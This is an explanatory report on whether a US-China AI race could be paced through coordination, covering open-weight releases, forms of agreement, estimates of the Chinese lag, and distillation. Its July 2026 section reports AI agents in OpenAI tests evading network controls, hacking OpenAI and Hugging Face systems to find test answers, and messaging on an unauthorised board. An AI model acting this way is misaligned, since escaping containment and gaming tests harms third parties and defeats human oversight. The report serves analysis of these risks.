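# Can a US-China AI race be managed through coordination when Chinese open-weight labs are major competitors?

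## What is the race, and what would managing it mean?

The US-China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, backed by their governments, to build the most capable general-purpose AI models and get the rest of the world to use them. A handful of American developers have the most capable models at present, known as frontier models, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Most of the leading Chinese labs release their finished models online for anyone to download, which their American rivals mostly avoid. In 2026 people at the American companies, and then officials, began to talk about pacing, or deliberately slowing or pausing the development or release of frontier models. The obvious difficulty is that a follower could keep developing models and giving them away.

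US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepts the word "race", but not everyone does. In November 2026 he said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, suggests that the two sides may have different goals, since Chinese labs may be content to offer models that are somewhat weaker and much cheaper.

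### How developers make and release a frontier model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets its strength. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

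Training sets a model's weights in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is poorly suited to doing what a user wants.

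Post-training turns that base model into something useful. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a reward if the result is good, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the reward. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem or a piece of code, the developer can repeat this on a very large scale without human graders. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests. Then they test it and either build a product around it and release it, or keep it in house, where they can use it for months without anyone outside seeing it.

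All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run models. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shook stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of a lab's compute usually goes to experiments rather than the final training run, and serving customers takes more on top of that. A lab with little compute tries fewer ideas, trains smaller models and turns customers away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity.

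The gap in compute spending between US and Chinese labs is large. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the better-known Chinese labs, combined. Epoch AI concludes, on what it concedes is limited evidence, that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Governments can also restrict access to compute by controlling the sale of chips. The United States limits which chips China may buy by using export controls, rules that forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology abroad or require a license for it.

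A developer chooses how much access to give others to its model. Bengio and colleagues describe the options as a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company has access. Further along, people can use the model through an app or send it requests from their own software through a programming interface (an API). A model released this way is closed. It stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor its use, limit it, or withdraw the model.

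An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People often say "open source" instead, which usually overstates the case, because the training data and training code tend to stay private. The licence may carry conditions too, as Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out. And "anyone" needs a qualification at the top end. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

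A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot reverse the release (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Hosting sites can take the files down, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model or make them install a fix. People at a Chinese lab that publishes its own weights share these concerns. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at that lab, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and the other five work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation.

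The same framework lists many benefits of openness. Outside researchers can audit the model directly instead of relying on the developer's account of its behaviour. A hospital or a bank can keep sensitive data on its own machines. Speakers of languages that the big companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and poorer countries get access to systems that they could never afford to train. Any proposal to restrict open weights has to weigh the loss of these benefits.

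### The developers

The table lists the companies that matter most for pacing. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) describes the general split between the two countries. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that found more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing strong models.

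| Developer | Main models | Does it publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT | Not for its main models; it published two others, named gpt-oss, in August 2025 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | No |
| Google (US) | Gemini | Not for Gemini |
| Meta (US) | Llama, then Muse | Yes for Llama and Muse Glimmer; no for Muse Spark |
| xAI (US) | Grok | Older versions only |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Yes |
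| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Many, though not all |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi | Yes |
| Z.ai, or Zhipu (China) | GLM | Yes |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo | Yes |
| Tencent (China) | Hunyuan | Some |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao | Some |

Companies switch between open and closed releases. Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, but in August it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had argued for closed models, but under pressure from successful open ones the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Epoch AI noticed Alibaba leaning towards closed releases in the spring of 2026, but in July Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8.

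Chinese labs publish their weights mostly for commercial reasons. A startup with few chips struggles to serve users while training its next model, and open weights let others host the current one. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek won in 2025 showed other Chinese startups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the Chinese labs as "fast followers" that gave up revenue in exchange for trust and worldwide adoption.

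The Chinese government may yet change the terms on which its labs release open models. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed restricting exports of the most advanced models, including their weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to continue releasing models openly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

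### What "coordination" can mean

People who argue about coordination on AI often have different arrangements in mind, and an objection that rules out one may not apply to another.

The smallest form of coordination is an agreement among labs in one country. For example, the leading American developers might agree not to train models beyond a certain level of capability until their safeguards meet a common standard. Only a few companies would have to sign, and they could do so without involving diplomats, but the agreement would not cover Chinese labs.

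Labs could also make agreements across the border. That would bring in the followers, although a company can only promise what its government allows. The framework by Tse and colleagues falls well short of such an agreement, but it could contribute to one. After workshops in Paris and Shanghai, a Chinese lab put its name to a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, and other developers could adopt it.

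Governments can agree to warn each other when an AI system causes harm that might cross borders, and perhaps to compare how they test models. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on what the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This kind of arrangement doesn't require either side to slow down or change what it builds.

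The most demanding arrangement is a deal between governments to limit AI development or release, which both would then impose on their own companies. Each side would need a way to verify that the other is complying. By contrast, the understanding that Bessent described in November restricts how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the labs. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition.

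Anyone who wants to slow the frontier must also decide whether to limit training or release. A limit on training prevents a capability from being developed, while a limit on release lets the lab build the model but keeps it from everyone outside the lab, or from all but a few chosen customers. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and stops rivals from using it for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. But the lab can still run the model itself and may well use it for AI research, so a limit on release alone could leave the leader further ahead than before.

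Release limits also affect the two kinds of developer differently. The owner of a closed model can give some users access, watch what happens and then withdraw access. An open-weight developer has to make a single decision, because it can't recall the weights once it publishes them. Outsiders will at least notice when it publishes, whereas a training run inside a data centre may leave no public trace for months.

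### July 2026

The event that did most to start debate about pacing involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet during internal tests of hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, but no person directed the attack. The agents were largely trying to cheat by looking for the answers to a test they could not pass honestly.

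An independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had never authorised (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that some of their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A rule about releases would not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened before any release.

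On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which one independent ranking placed third in the world, and on 27 July it published the model's weights. In its late-August account of the intrusion, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and accepted that it might have to pace its models' capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead of them. It also predicted that many models from other developers, "including open-source ones", would soon be able to carry out such an intrusion. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in saying this. If the prediction is right, though, anyone will soon be able to download a model with this ability. Calls for a wider slowdown followed, and by mid-September fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down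 AI* (2026).

If the American labs slow down, the Chinese labs may keep going and catch up, in which case the Americans will have given up their lead for a delay of a few months. The Chinese labs may slow down too, because they learn from American models and depend in part on American chips, or because the Chinese government comes to fear the same systems. Or they may continue at their own speed and publish what the American labs have decided to withhold, which could not be undone.

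## How far behind the American labs are the Chinese ones?

Most of the careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some estimates fall well outside that range, mainly because evaluators choose different tests.

The size of the gap affects pacing because some Americans think of the lead as the time by which they could slow down without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Qian quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

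### Looking backward and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two meanings of "gap". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Past scores and release dates are enough to calculate the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI itself will speed up research. If the follower improves more slowly than the leader recently did, the forward-looking gap is longer.

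The forward-looking gap matters more for a pause. If the American labs stopped improving their models today, this gap would be how long the Chinese labs took to catch up, assuming they kept improving at the same speed with no new American models to learn from.

Even the backward-looking gap takes some work to measure, because labs release models every few weeks or months and an American model rarely has the same score as a Chinese one. An analyst can find the American models that score just below and just above the Chinese model and count the months since each came out, or fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. The first method gives the gap on the day the Chinese model appears. After that, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases something better, so it is smallest in estimates made in the week of a big Chinese release.

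### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and the choice of benchmark can decide how far behind the Chinese labs appear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with several American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April under a restricted programme. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school maths problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. These problems are too easy to separate the two models. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to measure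 all models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the questions in advance. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026). He thinks Chinese labs teach to the test, possibly without realising it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that private tests can also make the gap look larger than it is. People who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret from the Chinese developer, and if those companies run the model badly, its score falls.

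Combining many tests reduces reliance on any single one. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, does this in its Intelligence Index and decides how much each test counts. In the version scaling01 used, tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the score. Scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability.

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a statistical method called item response theory, which came from the analysis of exams. Each benchmark has two numbers. Its difficulty is the capability that a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model has a single number, its capability. The predicted score is

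predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 155 should score 73% if the slope is 0.2, but only 56% if the slope is 0.05. A computer adjusts all the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

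A model can get an ECI score without taking every test, and a test that every strong model passes has little effect on the comparison between them. But the ECI reduces each model to one number, so a model that is good at coding but weak at maths can score the same as one that is fairly good at both. Scores also change as new results come in.

CAISI uses a simpler version without slopes, in which every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

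### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Before the announcement, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

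Moonshot reported that K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts. Scaling01 concludes that K3 was comparable to the American frontier at coding, but that Moonshot's results could not show that it was better overall.

The Artificial Analysis index ranked K3 third in the world. The American model scoring just below K3 had come out 1.6 months before it, and the one scoring just above had come out 1.2 months before it. The fitted trend lines for the two countries gave a larger gap of 2.9 months, because earlier Chinese models had been further behind.

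The ECI gave a larger gap. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published by then, which placed K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines put the gap at 6.1 months. The score itself is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On the scores that Epoch AI had published that spring, that range runs roughly from GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so K3 could have been anywhere from about three to seven months behind.

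K3 did better on the kinds of task that the Artificial Analysis index weights most heavily than on others. Before Epoch AI's results came out, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict its ECI, based on how the two indices were related for earlier models. The prediction was 158.3, nearly three points too high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

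The two indices also lead to very different forecasts. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but would never catch up if the ECI trends did.

scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic had only published a score on its own version of the ECI, which scaling01 converted to about 161. If Moonshot and Z.ai each keep to their own trend, they will reach that score in the last days of December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group reaches it in March 2027, after 11 months. These figures are rough. The interval for Z.ai alone runs from 6.6 to 12.5 months, even if the converted score is right.

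In June, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, similarly forecast that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). He has an obvious reason to be optimistic in public, although Epoch AI quotes him as saying earlier in the year that the gap might be widening.

### Estimates from other evaluators

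Scaling01's estimate came within days of K3's announcement and drew mostly on other people's results. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. UK AISI released its first public estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI tracks the average lag of the best open-weight models from any country. All the figures in the table measure past lags.

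| Evaluator | Model | What the tests cover | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General capability (preliminary ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and maths | 8 |
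| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, software, science and maths | About 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 |

Epoch AI's estimated gap of four months corresponds to eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and seven points. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, so it would shrink if an American company released a very strong open model, even if no Chinese lab had improved. It is also an average, and the gap at any given time can be larger or smaller. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro five months earlier.

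CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the least flattering to a Chinese lab. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as American models that were two months old, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. CAISI is part of the US government, so a Chinese reader might suspect it of bias, but it did reproduce DeepSeek's reported score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

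CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was most similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

UK AISI's estimate covers only hacking and comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. The easiest are suited to a technically minded beginner, and the hardest to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models from four months earlier. The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also says it probably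 underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Most of UK AISI's 2025 measurements put open models six to ten months behind, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by the summer of 2026. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps.

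The two institutes then tested K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In another test, it had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did so on none. K3's overall hacking score rests on that one test, so the institutes give it a wide margin of error. Even so, K3 was far behind the best American models at breaking into software, although it had beaten them at building web pages.

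### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all of these estimates count from the day a company released or announced a model, but developers have better models before then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from that date instead of its launch would add six weeks to each of scaling01's forward-looking estimates. The blogger thezvi allows in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* (2026) that one could place GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, but only by using public release dates and leaving out models of the Mythos class.

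Releases were an especially poor measure of the gap in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 was also late. Scaling01 suspects that both companies were still holding back stronger models in July because they weren't sure what the government would let them release, and that this was the main reason K3 seemed to have caught up. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the companies' unreleased models.

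Chinese labs also have unreleased models, so the published gap is off by the difference between how long each side waits to release a model. Outsiders don't know either delay. If American labs wait three months and Chinese labs wait one, the true gap is two months larger than the published one.

This would be a serious problem under an agreement that limited releases but not training. American labs could keep improving their in-house models while public scores made China appear to be catching up. Politicians might then abandon the agreement in the mistaken belief that the gap had narrowed.

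### Has the gap widened since July?

The gap has probably widened, although the evidence is weaker than some of the reporting suggests. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But a ranking doesn't measure how many months behind a model is, and two or three releases from one company can push a rival down several places.

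In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. This lag is towards the upper end of UK AISI's range from July, but the two groups used different tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. A September report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found a similar lag of about seven months in a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

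Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described the hacking result in late November as a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch AI's finding covered only hacking, and it measured how long ago closed models had reached GLM-5.3's score. The article also says that Chinese models may fall nine months behind if new barriers to distillation slow the Chinese labs further, but this is a guess, and the article gives no source for the number.

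In the same article's more recent scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the June scores as 60 for Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2. The gap went from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The best Chinese score fell from 51 to 47 even though K3 had ranked above GLM-5.2 in July, so at least some of the change came from the new scale. The American lead on this index may well have grown, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

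Chinese state media gave a very different picture that autumn. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That difference is in scores and is compatible with a lag of several months. On a test where the best models all score above 90 percent, a model half a year behind may lose only a few points.

### Who uses the models

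A lab can be months behind and still win customers, particularly if its models are cheap. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Adoption is therefore a second measure of how competitive the Chinese labs are, though it is harder to observe than capability.

Downloads are the most obvious statistic for open-weight models, but they can understate or overstate use. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist may download ten models and never run them. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese AI models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to low cost, freedom to customise and performance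 close to the frontier, and said that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, gives a better idea of actual use. At the beginning of July, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models there. Epoch AI had noticed in April that several of the most popular models on the service were Chinese, but it warned against reading much into this, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models and probably care more about price than most. The figures also miss some use of Chinese models, because they leave out anyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

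*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that, over time, more developers were competing near the top and usage was spreading out among them. It used data from OpenRouter and from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of frontier model use with the index that American competition authorities apply to mergers. The result was about 1,150, equivalent to a market of roughly nine equally large companies. The authorities call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800, so customers who lose access to one model have plenty of others to choose from.

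Some of them did switch in June, when Washington's restrictions made Fable 5 unavailable and GPT-5.6 was late. Experts told Geo News that both events had increased global demand for GLM-5.2. Worries about data security still kept many American companies away from Chinese models, especially in banking and other regulated industries. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that the United States must not do anything that slowed its companies down. The episode lasted only a few weeks and involved a newly released model with excellent reviews, so it is hard to say how many customers would leave during a longer slowdown. But it suggests that American labs could lose business to Chinese ones well before they lost their technical lead.

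## Would Chinese progress slow if American labs slowed?

Chinese progress would probably slow but not stop if American labs slowed, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models but also make progress of their own. Nobody has measured well how much of their progress depends on American models. The answer largely determines whether the United States could set the pace of AI development alone or would need China's agreement.

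### The case for pacing alone

Many Americans believe both that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down and that Chinese labs advance by copying American models. *America First*, an online essay written after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, points out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. A lab that depends on copying has nothing new to copy once the leader stops releasing better models. If Chinese labs do depend on copying, a slowdown by American labs alone would slow Chinese labs too, without a treaty.

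Such a slowdown could also start much sooner than a global one. But the essay calls the idea speculation, based mostly on "a few interesting tweets". It also acknowledges that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use.

### How labs with little compute keep up

Anthropic has ten times as much compute as startups such as MiniMax and Zhipu, and OpenAI has even more. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI also used about ten times as much compute to train o1, the first reasoning model, as DeepSeek used to train R1.

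China's bigger technology companies have more money than the startups but still spend far less than their American counterparts. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

A lab with little compute can invent more efficient methods, copy frontier labs' methods, or train on the outputs of frontier models. Epoch AI examined whether these could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute and concluded that they probably couldn't. For pacing, though, it matters more whether each would still work if the leading lab stopped advancing, because a tenfold advantage in compute doesn't keep a lab ahead if the lab isn't using it to train better models.

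Chinese labs could keep inventing methods whatever American labs did. They already invent many, partly out of necessity. Chan gives the example of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation needed to relate each word in a text to the others, and which Z.ai has since adopted. Moonshot has developed its own method for the same problem. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot tried it in an experimental model in 2025 and cut memory use by up to 75%. On inputs of a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the model generated text up to six times faster.

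Epoch AI doubts that such labs can out-invent their richer rivals. Testing a new method takes compute, and some methods only help in very large models. American labs can also afford higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI made most of the biggest advances, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But if American labs paused, Chinese labs could narrow the gap just by continuing to improve, without having to out-invent them.

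Copying a method is easier than inventing one, and it can begin before the inventor publishes any details. In late 2020, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of the design had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took half the compute. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of o1. Sometimes rivals can reproduce a result just from knowing that it is possible, because they then put their effort into achieving it.

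Copying has limits even when the leading lab keeps advancing. Epoch AI notes that a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would advance further in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying, they have to do much of the work of finding out what succeeds. If American labs stopped producing new methods, Chinese labs could copy the remaining ones, but would then need their own ideas.

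### What distillation can transfer

Distillation originally meant only training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model because they see only the words it produces.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write new training problems and solutions, reveal its step-by-step reasoning (which American companies try to hide), remove errors and duplicates from existing data, and grade the weaker model's work during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as translating a large piece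 of software into another programming language without breaking its features.

DeepSeek's experiments give some idea of how much distillation can transfer. The company used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the results that Epoch AI collected on two sets of maths problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Size is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

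| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it lost more than half on the other two tests. None of the distilled models matched R1 on any of the three tests. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between tests, no single test is a good guide to it.

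There is little evidence on how much distillation improves broader ability. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5's answers to the smaller model's only 56% of the time. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation lets a lab get several times as much out of its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

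### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

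Anthropic said that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, and that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is accurate, MiniMax wanted the newest American model as soon as it appeared, as one would expect of a lab that learns from the leader.

The US government repeated the accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation let foreign companies release models that only seem to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of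 the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

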